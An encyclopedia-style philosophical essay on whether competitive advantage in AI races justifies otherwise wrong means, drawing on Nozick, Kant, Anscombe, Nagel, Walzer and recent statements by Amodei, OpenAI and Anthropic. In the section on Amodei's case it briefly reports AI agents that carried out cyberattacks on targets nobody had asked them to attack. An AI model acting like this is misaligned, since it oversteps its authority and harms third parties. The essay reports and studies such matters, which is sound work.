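# Whether Strategic Advantage Can Justify Otherwise Impermissible Means in Technology Competition

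## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies and governments that compete over a powerful technology sometimes do things that most people would ordinarily call wrong, and defend themselves by saying that if they hold back, someone worse will win. The argument from advantage is the claim that winning or keeping a lead over a worse rival justifies an act that would otherwise be wrong. Similar arguments appear in older philosophy about war and political leadership. In recent years the argument has become common in the debate over artificial intelligence, where laboratories and states both believe that a lot depends on who gets ahead.

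OpenAI (2025) used a version of this argument in a March submission to the US government. The company wanted American law to keep letting AI developers train their models on copyrighted work. OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers would have such material anyway, and that if American companies lost access to it, "the race for AI is effectively over".

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that uses the same reasoning. The company has built Emma, a conscious computer emulation of a human brain, and makes her safe to sell by deceiving her, confining her and erasing her memory. It argues that treating her decently would take time, which would let less ethical rivals reach the market first and treat emulations like her far worse. Bradley and Saad are sceptical, pointing out that throughout history people have committed many atrocities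 against outsiders for the benefit of insiders. But they concede that the ethics of technological races is difficult, and they do not claim that such a defence could never succeed.

### The five premises

Written out in full, with M standing for the means in question, the argument goes like this:

1. A rival will take the lead unless we use M.
2. The rival's lead would be much worse than ours.
3. M would secure our lead.
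4. No acceptable alternative to M would do so.
5. Averting a harm that large justifies M.

The conclusion is that we may use M. The premise about alternatives is distinct from the opening one because people who warn that a rival will take the lead are usually comparing M with doing nothing. There may be a third course they have not considered, such as spending more money or striking a deal.

The premises that the rival will lead and that M will work are factual claims, specifically forecasts, and may turn out false. The premises that the rival's lead would be much worse and that no acceptable alternative exists are also mostly factual, but each includes a value judgement. For example, how the rival would behave is a forecast, but calling that behaviour much worse depends on a view about what matters. Only the last premise, that the harm justifies the means, is entirely moral. Perfect information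 about the rival could confirm or refute nearly all of the other premises, but not this one.

People who use the argument seldom separate these claims. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, noticed the same habit in the narrower case for an American race with China, and split that case into four theses:

- AI could in principle let a superpower dominate the world.
- It would be good for the United States to get there first.
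- The United States can do so soon enough to justify the cost.
- Trying is its best bet even after rivals react.

Advocates usually argue for the last of these and say little about the others. But someone can accept that such an AI is possible, and prefer that Americans have it, while doubting that anyone can build it soon.

OpenAI's submission can be analyzed in the same way. Its main evidence that the American lead is fragile is the progress of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. That progress is decent evidence of a close rival, but much weaker evidence that access to copyrighted work would decide the race, which the argument requires.

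### The medical-records case

A hypothetical case helps isolate the moral premise. A laboratory is six months behind a less scrupulous rival and could catch up by training its next model on the medical records of ten million people without their consent. It correctly believes that the rival will otherwise lead, that the rival's lead would do great harm, that using the records would close the gap, and that no more acceptable method would do so. The remaining question is whether the laboratory may use the records.

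Many people will hesitate here. Nobody physically harms the patients, and most of them would never find out. But people tell doctors things they tell no one else, on the understanding that the doctors will keep them private.

In a variant of this case, the laboratory would catch up by performing harmful experiments on prisoners instead of using the records. The rival, the six-month gap and the amount of harm averted are all the same. Far fewer people will hesitate, because the answer seems plainly to be no. Since none of the facts about the race has changed, the difference must come from the moral premise, and in particular from what M is. So a defender of the argument has to show both how large the advantage is and that an advantage of that size is enough to justify this means.

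### Three kinds of means

Some acts are wrong in themselves, regardless of the law or the outcome. Experimenting on unwilling people is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) sets out one explanation of the wrong, which is that each person has a right not to be used merely as a means to other people's benefit without consenting to it. In an influential version of this view, the right covers a person's body, labour and talents. This right explains why nearly everyone condemns a surgeon who kills one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. The prisoners in the altered case have the same complaint as that patient.

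Other acts impose a risk of harm without aiming at it. A company that releases an unsafe system, for example, does not intend to injure anyone, but it may still do wrong even if nobody is hurt. Bradley and Saad assume that exposing people to undue risk can wrong them whether or not harm follows. But many philosophers treat risking a harm as less serious than intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some views on which good enough consequences can justify risking a death but never intentional killing. The argument from advantage is therefore harder to rule out here than in the case of the prisoners. The theory is also less settled, because philosophers who believe in strict prohibitions have only recently begun to work out how those prohibitions apply when nobody knows whether the harm will occur.

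Other acts, such as copying protected work or dropping a public pledge, break a rule or a promise. How wrong they are depends on whether the rule is a good one and applies to the act, or on whether the promise was binding. This gives the person accused an extra defence. OpenAI, for instance, maintains that training on copyrighted work is lawful "fair use", the American doctrine that permits certain uses of protected material, because its models learn patterns from the works and do not reproduce them for the public. If the legal and moral case for fair use holds, the company has no wrong to justify and does not need the argument from advantage.

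Pledges raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The company replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

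Anthropic (2026) describes the old policy as a "voluntary framework", which does little to settle whether it was a promise, because people make most promises voluntarily. The policy had provided for regular updates from the start, which matters more because it gave anyone who relied on the policy some warning that it might change. Even so, a reader of the original commitment to pause could fairly have expected it to hold when competitors sped up, since that is when pausing would put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

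These categories overlap. Dropping a pledge to pause, for example, may also expose the public to risk. The medical-records case falls into all of them, because the laboratory breaks confidentiality rules, exposes ten million people to the chance of a leak, and arguably uses them for a purpose they never agreed to. It is not obvious whether a medical record belongs with a person's body and labour or is only information about them, which may be why people disagree about this case but not about the prisoners. The practical danger is that an argument made for one category will be used to justify an act in another. Someone may show convincingly that a rival's lead would be bad enough to excuse a company from an outdated licensing rule, but they would need a separate argument to justify releasing a system that might kill people.

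### Justifying and excusing

In ordinary speech, "excuse" covers two different defences, which the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished in *A Plea for Excuses* (1961). A person who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong, while a person who offers an excuse denies being responsible for it. If the laboratory's director argues that using the records was the right decision, the director is offering a justification. If a technician loaded them by accident, believing them to be public data, the technician has an excuse, but the patients have still been wronged.

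The argument from advantage is meant as a justification. Its defenders offer it before the act, as a reason to go ahead, and anyone in the same position could use it too. When criticized, they often fall back on a weaker claim, closer to an excuse, that the competition left them no choice. Commercial pressure may reduce the blame a director deserves, but it does not make the decision correct or cancel what the company owes to the people it wronged.

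Cases of mistaken belief are harder to classify. Suppose the director had good reason to believe that the rival was six months ahead, and it later emerges that the rival's project had stalled. Was the director justified in using the records, or merely excused? *Justifications and Excuses* traces disagreement over this question to what people think a justification applies to. People who ask whether the agent was justified tend to make reasonable belief the test, while those who ask whether the action was justified are more inclined to look at whether the facts supported it. The answer matters here because much of the argument consists of forecasts about a competitor whose work is secret.

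### Commercial leads and national security

A strategic advantage is a lead that improves one competitor's position relative to its rivals, such as a chip maker's one-year lead in processors. Most such leads are commercial, and the company that holds one earns more and hires better people until the others catch up. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison perhaps "won" that race and grew rich, but the balance of power between nations did not change, and today every developed country has electricity. If AI resembles electricity in this respect, it is hard to see how losing the lead could be the enormous harm that the argument needs.

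A state can point to something weightier, the safety of its people from attack or coercion. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, was speaking about a nation's position, not a firm's, when he said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. Qi (2026) reported the remark in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, along with the view of Chinese experts that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China.

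Companies have a reason to borrow the state's version of the argument, and OpenAI did so openly when it described copyright as a matter of national security as well as competitiveness. But the claim that a company's competitive success improves national security needs separate support. If the less scrupulous rival in the medical-records case is a domestic company, the laboratory's success does nothing for the country's defences. If the rival is foreign, anyone making the argument must still explain how a better model would give the country power over other nations. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a "lead in AI" refers to, how large the lead must be and how long it would have to last.

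The most extreme strategic advantage is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other relevant areas large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Mateusz takes the term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state whose AI could disable every other country's weapons, and keep them disabled, would have such an advantage. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds two qualifications. The advantage depends on circumstances, so a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a country that can ruin its enemies can't necessarily rule them, particularly if they can strike back.

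Prominent advocates of an American lead use other terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz reads both as equivalent to Bostrom's term. That seems a little hasty, since a country can be militarily superior without being able to dominate everyone. The distinction affects how bad losing would be, because a competitor can recover from an ordinary defeat but perhaps not from a decisive one. It is disputed whether any lead in AI would be decisive.

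In another version of the argument, the danger is a later race. *In defense of the arms races that end arms races* argues that starting a race may make sense for someone who expects to win by starting now, if a nastier race is otherwise inevitable. The premises have the same form, but the defender now has to predict two races, one of which has not begun.

### The vocabulary of the disagreement

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right or wrong depends only on how good its outcome is. A consequentialist would have to approve even the experiments on prisoners if they led to the best outcome with every effect counted.

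A side constraint is a limit on what one may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations of that same limit. People in the AI safety debate often call it a "deontological bar", after deontology, the family of moral theories that forbid some acts even when they would do more good than harm. Someone who accepts a side constraint against experimenting on unwilling people will not experiment on one prisoner to stop a rival from experimenting on a hundred.

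In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) observe that some people who believe in constraints think a constraint may be broken when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. Threshold deontology is the view that side constraints hold until the harm to be averted is extremely large. A threshold deontologist might forbid the laboratory to take the records to save its business, but allow it to take them to save a million lives. The political philosopher Michael Walzer uses the term "supreme emergency" for an imminent and exceptionally horrifying danger that may permit breaking the rules of war. His example is Britain in 1940, facing a Nazi victory.

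Dirty hands is the idea that a leader may be right to do something that is still wrong and leaves the leader guilty. A minister has dirty hands after turning over the medical records to prevent a disaster, and owes the patients an apology and perhaps a resignation. The idea fits awkwardly with Austin's distinction, because the minister neither denies that the act was wrong nor disclaims responsibility for it.

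The remaining terms concern what rivals do. Replaceability means that if one person or company declines to do something, another will do it, as when an engineer refuses to prepare the records and a colleague prepares them instead. Unilateral restraint means giving up an advantage whatever rivals do, as when the laboratory leaves the records alone even if its competitor is already using them. Conditional restraint means giving up an advantage provided rivals do the same, as when the laboratory offers to leave the records alone if its competitor will too, and lets inspectors check. If the competitor would accept and keep to that offer, the laboratory had an acceptable alternative, and its argument for taking the records fails on factual grounds.

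## The case for judging by outcomes

Someone who judges acts by their outcomes would say that the laboratory in the medical-records case should compare what would happen if it took the records with what would happen if it did not, and choose the better outcome. The patients' loss counts, but so do the losses of everyone the rival would harm. A person who would die if the rival took the lead can fairly ask why the patients' confidentiality mattered more than a life.

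### The expected-outcome test

Nobody knows in advance who will win a race, so the comparison has to use probabilities. On this view the laboratory may use the means M if

(p₀ − p₁) × H > C + S

Here p₀ is the rival's chance of winning if the laboratory does not use M, and p₁ is the rival's chance if it does. H is how much worse the rival's victory would be than the laboratory's own. C is the direct harm of M, and S is the harm of its side effects. The harm that M prevents on average must exceed the harm it causes.

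Side effects are easy to leave out when judging an act by its outcomes. Other laboratories may copy the one that took the records. The rival may retaliate, perhaps by dropping its own safety tests to stay ahead. Patients who learn what happened may stop telling their doctors the truth.

Some invented figures show how the test works. Suppose the rival's victory would be as bad as a million extra deaths. Suppose also that the loss of privacy for ten million people is as bad as 500 deaths, and that 1,500 patients die because they no longer trust doctors enough to seek help. The total harm equals 2,000 deaths, so taking the records is worthwhile if it cuts the rival's chance of winning by more than 0.2 percentage points.

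In the case as described, the outcomes easily justify the laboratory's use of the records. It would certainly lose without the records but would draw level with its rival if it used them, so its chance of winning rises from zero to perhaps a half. That prevents 500,000 deaths on average, which is 250 times the harm to patients. The conclusion would hold even if the harm to patients were ten times greater or the harm from the rival's victory ten times smaller.

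A real director would know much less. If the rival has a dozen other strengths, the records might improve the laboratory's chances by only one in a thousand, so taking them would prevent 1,000 deaths on average and cause 2,000. The decision therefore depends on p₀ − p₁, the difference this one act makes to who wins, which is also the estimate with the least evidence. The director can study earlier data breaches to judge the harm to patients, but there have not been enough AI races to judge the effect of one dataset. Imitation shrinks the difference further. If the rival responds by taking ten million records of its own, the gap reopens, and twenty million people have lost their privacy with no lasting gain for the laboratory.

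The larger the stakes, the less M has to reduce the rival's chance of winning. If the rival's victory would kill all eight billion people alive, reducing its probability by one in four million would justify 2,000 deaths. But nobody can distinguish a reduction that small from no reduction, or from a slight increase, so the possibility of extinction does not by itself justify M. At that scale, the test gives no usable guidance unless the evidence that M works is much better than a guess.

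The prisoners are a harder problem for this view. If the experiments killed a hundred of them and the side effects led to another thousand deaths, the total would be lower than for the medical records, so the laboratory would have a better case for the experiments. A consequentialist can reply that a society which experiments on prisoners would suffer far worse side effects. This may well be true, but it makes the prisoners' safety depend on a forecast. Alternatively, a consequentialist can accept the result and say that our horror comes from ordinary life, where such experiments never save a million people.

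### The duty to protect citizens

The expected-outcome test counts everyone's losses equally, but governments can also appeal to their duty to protect their own people. A pacifist who refuses to fight back mainly risks their own life, and we may admire them for it. A defence minister who refuses risks the lives of millions of people who never agreed to the policy and who rely on the minister for their safety. Leaving the country open to coercion can then be a moral failure in itself, even if the minister does it for moral reasons. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the state's interest in protecting its population as legitimate and "often existential".

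Political realists treat the national interest as the dominant value in politics, and Coady (2018), in *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands*, observes that a few of their statements suggest politics has a different morality of its own. The argument from office doesn't depend on this stronger claim, since parents may put their own child first without supposing that ordinary morality no longer applies to them.

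However, a government's duty to protect its citizens doesn't settle what it may do to protect them. A bodyguard must protect the client but may not shoot bystanders to do so. The rival's government also owes the same duty to its own citizens. If the duty is enough to permit Washington to take the records, it is enough to permit Beijing to do the same, so the duty doesn't determine which side ought to win. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing might serve a nation's self-interest, but that if morality counts people everywhere equally, the nation morally ought to race only if its victory would be much better for the world. Applying that test requires comparing outcomes.

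Companies are in an even weaker position, since nobody elected their directors to defend the country. A laboratory that claims to be helping a government do its duty would at least have to show that the government wants the help.

### Dirty hands

If the laboratory passes the test, or the minister's duty is strong enough, on either argument they did the right thing and have nothing to answer for. Many people think this leaves something out, because the patients still seem to have a complaint. Walzer's *Political Action* (1973) took up this thought, starting from a dispute over whether a person can ever face a choice between two wrongs. Thomas Nagel feared that this happens when someone must either break an important moral principle or let a disaster occur. R. B. Brandt thought it was impossible, since a person could always resolve the dilemma by following guidelines and making calculations.

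Walzer sided with Nagel and gave two examples. In one, a politician who opposes torture learns that rebels have hidden bombs around the capital, and orders the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where they are. In the other, a good candidate wins votes by promising school construction contracts to a corrupt ward boss who controls a local party machine. Walzer thought each politician might be right to act this way. But he also thought the rule against torture or bribery still holds when a politician has good reason to break it, so the act remains a wrong and the politician ought to feel guilty.

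The idea of dirty hands is much older than its name, which Walzer adapted from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces the tradition to Niccolò Machiavelli, who advised in *The Prince* that a ruler who wants to survive must learn how not to be good. Machiavelli showed little interest in how such a ruler should feel about it, a question that greatly interested the German sociologist Max Weber. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he contrasted people who do what is right and leave the results to God with people who hold themselves answerable for the foreseeable results. Weber thought a politician must accept that responsibility, even though it puts the politician's soul at risk because politics works through force. Walzer thought Machiavelli's ruler was too untroubled and Weber's politician suffered too privately. He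 wanted other people to decide the penalty, by blaming or punishing whoever did the wrong.

A consequentialist might welcome the guilt, because leaders who feel it will be slower to order torture next time. But the consequentialist thinks the guilt is useful even though the act was not wrong, while Walzer thinks leaders are right to feel guilty because the act was wrong. In *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, Tillyris contrasts Walzer's view with theories that treat moral conflicts as puzzles with a solution "without remainder".

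In the medical-records case, whether a justified act can still wrong someone has practical consequences. If taking the records was simply right, the laboratory could keep it secret forever, as long as secrecy did less harm than disclosure. But if the laboratory also wronged the patients, it owes them the truth and should accept whatever penalty follows.

This position is quite permissive, despite its emphasis on guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Walzer's 1973 examples, torture that might save hundreds of people and a bribe that only wins an election, fall far short of the near-catastrophe he later required for a supreme emergency. If beating a worse candidate can justify a bribe, beating a worse state in a technological race can presumably justify wrongdoing too. The risk is that regret becomes a formality, and leaders apologise and then do the same thing again. Public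 punishment would guard against that, but it is hard to punish a company for something it did in secret.

### The four assumptions behind racing

People who want their country to race for powerful AI mostly appeal to outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out the case for it before answering it. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They attribute four assumptions to those who favour racing:

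1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other actor is already racing, or is likely to.

AGI could lead to domination through its effects on the economy. It would automate most or all labour, and large groups of AGI systems would speed up science and industry. A country far ahead in wealth and technology would then be far ahead militarily.

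Supporters add that well-behaved AGI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so sooner is better. They also argue that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study, so a slower race would also slow safety research. If they are right about this, racing does less harm than it seems to, which lowers the right-hand side of the expected-outcome test.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the resulting choice as a game, in which higher numbers mean better outcomes:

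| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3 for us, 3 for the rival | 0 for us, 4 for the rival |
| **We race** | 4 for us, 0 for the rival | 2 for us, 2 for the rival |

We do better by racing whatever the rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if it holds back and 2 instead of 0 if it races. But when both sides race, each gets 2, and each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

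Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely only on the order of the game's numbers, which limits what the game can prove about an otherwise wrong act. Ranking the outcomes is enough to show that each side will want to race. But to apply the expected-outcome test, we must also know how much worse losing is, because we weigh that against the harm of M.

The four assumptions are also about racing in general. If they are true, the rival's victory is likely and terrible, so p₀ and H are both large. But like DeepSeek's progress as described in OpenAI's submission, they do not show that any particular means would change who wins. Someone could accept all four and still reject nearly every means a competitor proposed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves question whether AGI would bring domination and whether other countries are really racing.

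### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, who runs a company competing for an American lead in AI, has made a detailed case for that lead. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If one nation's military had this and other nations had nothing comparable, he thinks the others would be like mice at war with humans. In a June essay, he added that a government with 100 million AI geniuses could assign ten million each to military strategy, making drones and weapons research. A country only three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

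Amodei also fears that AI would strengthen repression inside autocracies. Repressive governments today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would remove that limit. China worries Amodei most because it has the second-best AI in the world, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Since each generation of AI can help build the next, the leading country might also pull further ahead, and Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would still deter it.

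In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei still agreed with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) had reported Bessent's view in June. Amodei argues that Chinese projects will risk losing control of their systems, which American companies are carefully preventing, and that even if the Chinese projects keep control, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily.

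The claim about control assumes that American developers are more careful, but the same essay has evidence against this. Amodei's main example of a dangerous failure is a swarm of agents from OpenAI, an American company, that carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The claim about military dominance is stronger because it does not depend on American companies being especially careful.

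A lead could also give a country time to be careful. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei said that if the two countries were neck and neck, there would be basically nothing to stop either from pushing ahead. The January essay describes a lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. This is perhaps the most attractive form of the argument from advantage, since the winner's extra time would benefit everyone, but it works only if the winner uses that time to be careful.

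*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects that autocracy concerns how a country treats its own people, and that the better test of a threat is whether the country is aggressive towards others. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people would probably suffer most. This affects the size of H. An American lead would not by itself stop the Chinese government from repressing its citizens, so a consequentialist may count that harm only to the extent that the lead would reduce it. Amodei thinks it could, because a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. But containing other governments goes well beyond self-defence, and Chinese leaders would have reason to see it as a threat.

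In the January essay, Amodei supports using AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines". These limits sound like side constraints, but they also make sense in terms of outcomes. H measures how much worse the rival's victory would be than our own. A democracy that wins by spying on all its citizens makes its own victory worse, which reduces H and weakens the reason for winning.

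Much of what Amodei recommends, such as refusing to sell advanced chips to China, is not ordinarily wrong and needs no special defence. Building a dangerous technology does need one, because it exposes everyone to risk, including people in countries outside the race. Amodei (2026) wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The expected-outcome test would require the same, since there is little to gain from beating a rival to a system that neither side can control.

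### Judging one's own cause

In a race, the people who make these estimates are usually competitors. H compares a laboratory's own victory with its rival's, so a laboratory that estimates H is also judging its own virtue. Small errors also multiply. If a director overestimates both the harm of the rival's victory and the effect of M by a factor of two, and counts only half of the harm M does, the estimated ratio of benefit to harm will be eight times too high.

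Governments are prone to settling the value of H before looking at the evidence. Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, reported that American officials cast their own country as the "superhero" of the contest. The Chinese experts in Global Times started from the opposite assumption and saw American policy as an attempt to contain China.

Companies also have money at stake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed rules for it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic has also stated that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment", a policy that an American developer stands to profit from. The policy may still be right and its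 supporters sincere, but sincere people often misjudge their own cause, so it would be better for someone else to make the estimate.

Competition makes the problem worse. If five laboratories each apply the test to the same dubious act and only one approves it, the act still happens. That laboratory is probably the one that overestimated the benefits most.

Amodei accepts much of this. In his January essay, he includes AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to gain power, and admits this is awkward for a chief executive to say. In his June essay, he adds that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and that each needs checks.

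A consequentialist can accept the whole objection and still deny that it supports side constraints. People who know they err in their own favour can correct for it, for example by never taking confidential records unless the benefit looks at least ten times as large as the harm. That margin would just cover the director's eightfold error.

A rule of thumb, unlike a side constraint, is worth following only because it leads to better results than deciding case by case, so people may break it when the evidence is good enough. Rule utilitarianism, which judges acts by whether they follow generally beneficial rules, is a more formal version of this idea. Coady notes that the usual accounts of rule utilitarianism tend to allow exceptions in situations much less serious than a supreme emergency.

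This reply is weak because the person who wants to break the rule also decides whether the evidence is good enough, and can keep raising the estimate until it clears the margin. Outsiders therefore have to do most of the checking. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside each AI company to verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models. They could correct a company's estimate of the harm it might cause. But they would have no special knowledge of how far a Chinese laboratory had got or what its government would do with a lead, and p₀ and H depend on both. Intelligence agencies know more about these things, but each agency works for one of the competitors. An impartial judge of the whole argument would need access to both sides' secrets, and neither government has much reason to grant it.

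## The case for limits no advantage can override

A director who accepts a side constraint can skip most of these estimates. If experimenting on unwilling prisoners is wrong whatever the benefit, it does not matter how far ahead the rival is or how badly it would behave. That alone makes side constraints attractive for people who tend to misjudge their own cause. But the philosophers who defend them go further and hold that the experiments would be wrong even if all the director's estimates were perfect.

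### Goals and constraints

The American philosopher Robert Nozick set out the idea of a side constraint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of a state that does little except protect people's rights. He noted that someone could care a great deal about rights and still think like a consequentialist by trying to minimise violations, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights".

Suppose a sheriff can calm a murderous mob only by framing an innocent man. Framing him would violate one person's rights, but a riot would violate many people's, so a sheriff who wants to minimise violations should frame him. If rights are side constraints, the sheriff must not frame him, even though the mob will then commit more violations.

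Constraints of this kind can't conflict with one another as long as rights are only claims to be left alone. The sheriff can then respect everyone's rights at once by refraining from certain acts, and the mob is responsible for what it does. But if the townspeople also have a right to the sheriff's protection, he will fail someone whatever he does. A defence minister who owes citizens protection is in the same position.

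Nozick prefers constraints because people are separate. I may sensibly put up with a painful hour at the dentist because I will be the one who avoids toothache later. Nozick argued that society is not a larger being that can likewise accept a loss in one place for a larger gain in another. The framed man bears the whole loss, other people get the gain, and nothing compensates him. According to an introduction to Nozick's thought (Essential Scholars, 2022), the constraints protect each person's capacity to form a plan for their own life and act on it.

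This argument may prove less than Nozick wanted. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, accuses him of an "illicit slide" from "to some extent" to "entirely". The framed man gets nothing in return, which is a strong reason not to frame him, but it does not obviously follow that no benefit to others, however large, could outweigh it. Nozick left open whether constraints give way to prevent a catastrophe.

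### What the victim could accept

Immanuel Kant gave an older ground for constraints in 1785, when he wrote that we must never treat people merely as means. The word "merely" matters because we use people as means all the time. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, but the driver has agreed to it and gets paid. Kant contrasted this with a borrower who gets a loan by promising repayment he does not intend to make. The lender cannot agree to the real arrangement because the borrower has hidden it. By this standard, a laboratory that secretly takes medical records wrongs even patients who would have agreed if asked.

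The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed Oxford's proposal to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, the president who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, Anscombe (1956) argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. By "innocent" she meant people who were not doing harm, whatever they thought of their government.

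Anscombe accepted that the bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives, given the conditions at the time. But she pointed out that the Allies had created those conditions by demanding unconditional surrender and disregarding Japanese attempts to negotiate. Historians still argue about what terms Japan would have accepted, but her general point holds regardless, because whether an act is necessary depends on the goal. A laboratory may need the records if it insists on being first, but it might have other options if it only wants the rival's system to be safe.

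This criticism concerns the premise that no acceptable alternative exists. Anscombe's moral claim doesn't depend on that premise, since she thought the bombing would have been murder even if nothing else could have ended the war.

*War and Massacre* (Nagel, 1972), published during the Vietnam War, tried to explain why some acts stay wrong even when their benefits are large. Nagel suggested that we may need to justify what we do to a person in terms we could offer to that person, not only to the world at large. A rescuer on a sinking ship could tell a passenger, "I have to leave you to save the others." But nobody could seriously tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to be burned to give their government an incentive to surrender.

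A consequentialist will reply that one could say that, and that a reasonable victim would recognize the numbers as a strong reason. Nagel answered that doing something horrible to a person puts you in a special relation to them, which you may have to defend by pointing to something about them. He admitted that this suggestion needed much more development.

Nagel's discussion of fair and dirty fighting makes this clearer. He imagines a candidate who is convinced that his opponent is an unscrupulous demagogue and who cannot beat him by conventional means. The candidate could blackmail the opponent over his wife's alcoholism, flatten his supporters' tyres on election day, stuff the ballot boxes or have him assassinated. Each might prevent a disaster, but Nagel thinks these methods attack whatever is vulnerable, when hostility should be aimed at the person who poses the threat and at what makes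 that person threatening. The prisoners in the altered medical-records case are even further from the proper target. They have no connection with the rival, and the laboratory would use them only because they are the easiest route to what it wants.

Nagel argues that the wish to keep one's hands clean can't be the basic reason against murder, because murder stains the murderer only if something is already wrong with it. This is a good answer to the charge that people who refuse to do terrible things care more about their own purity than about other people's lives, though it doesn't help those who die as a result of the refusal. Nagel also qualified his defence of strict limits. He thought that in the most extreme situations a person might have no choice but to do something terrible, and that even then it would "not become all right".

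### Why not commit one violation to prevent five?

Suppose five murderers are about to kill one victim each, and you can stop them all only by murdering a sixth person. Most people who believe in side constraints say you must not. But if murder is so bad, why not choose the option that leads to fewer murders? This is called the paradox of deontology. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, wrote of "a distinct air of paradox" around such views, though he recognised their appeal. The difficulty comes from the ordinary idea about rational choice that if you want something to happen less, you have a reason to take an option that reduces it.

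The argument from advantage has the same structure, with a worse competitor in place of the five murderers and whoever must suffer for us to stay ahead in place of the sixth victim. In Bradley and Saad's example, the company mistreats Emma so that less ethical rivals will not mistreat many other emulations. The argument is broader than the paradox because the harm to be prevented can be of any kind, such as poverty or conquest. It is also less certain, since the murders in the paradox will definitely stop, while a lead might achieve nothing. So anyone who refuses to commit one murder to prevent five should also refuse to commit one for a lead that would probably prevent five. A defender of the argument would have to say that the stakes in a technological race are vastly higher.

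*Nozick on Rights (2019)*, a University of Virginia lecture, compares a burning museum with a burning orphanage. Most people think you may destroy one painting to save five others, but not kill one orphan to save five others. We treat paintings as things of value and try to save as many as we can. The paradox rests on the assumption that we should treat rights violations similarly, as bad things to minimize. Defenders of constraints reject that assumption. As Nagel put it, their view requires that we "avoid murder at all costs, not that we prevent it at ...", but they still have to explain why.

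One explanation is that each person is responsible for their own conduct in a way that they aren't responsible for everyone else's. Each person's duty is not to commit murder themselves. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) describes this as the most popular answer to the paradox. It fits many ordinary duties. For example, I should keep my promise to you even if breaking it would lead five strangers to keep theirs. Some people appeal to a similar idea when they refuse to work for an AI company.

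But this explanation has trouble with a person's own future conduct. Suppose someone has planted a bomb that will kill five people and can now stop it only by killing a bystander. If the aim is to minimize one's own murders, the bomber should kill the bystander. D'Alessandro notes that several philosophers accept a duty to commit a smaller number of violations now to avoid committing a larger number later. A laboratory's director could exploit this by arguing that the company should steal the records today because falling behind would tempt it to experiment on prisoners next year.

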